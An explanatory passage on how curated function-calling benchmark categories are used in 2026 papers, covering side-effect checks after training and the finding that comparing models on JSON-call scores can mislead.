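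Researchers can also rerun the items after every change to a model, because most need only one output, no outside service and no model as judge. *When History Lies* (2026), a paper on training models to handle misleading conversation histories, used the curated categories to check for side effects of the training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 79.58 before training and 80.45 after it. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the researchers needed only to show that the model hadn't lost its ordinary function-calling skill.

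Other papers from 2026 use the categories in the same controlled way. Popescu and colleagues compared looped and ordinary versions of a model, and *ParaTool* tested a method for storing knowledge of tools in a model's parameters instead of its prompt. Researchers making such comparisons can answer their question with a test that leaves out a great deal, as long as the change they are studying affects something the test measures.

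Comparing different models is riskier. With JSON calls, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 81.9% of Patel and colleagues' items right, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, got 72.2%. The margins of error were about 4 and 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.8% when it wrote scripts, which suggests that many of its failures came from how it made JSON calls rather than from misunderstanding the requests. A developer who used the JSON scores to measure general competence would have chosen the older model.
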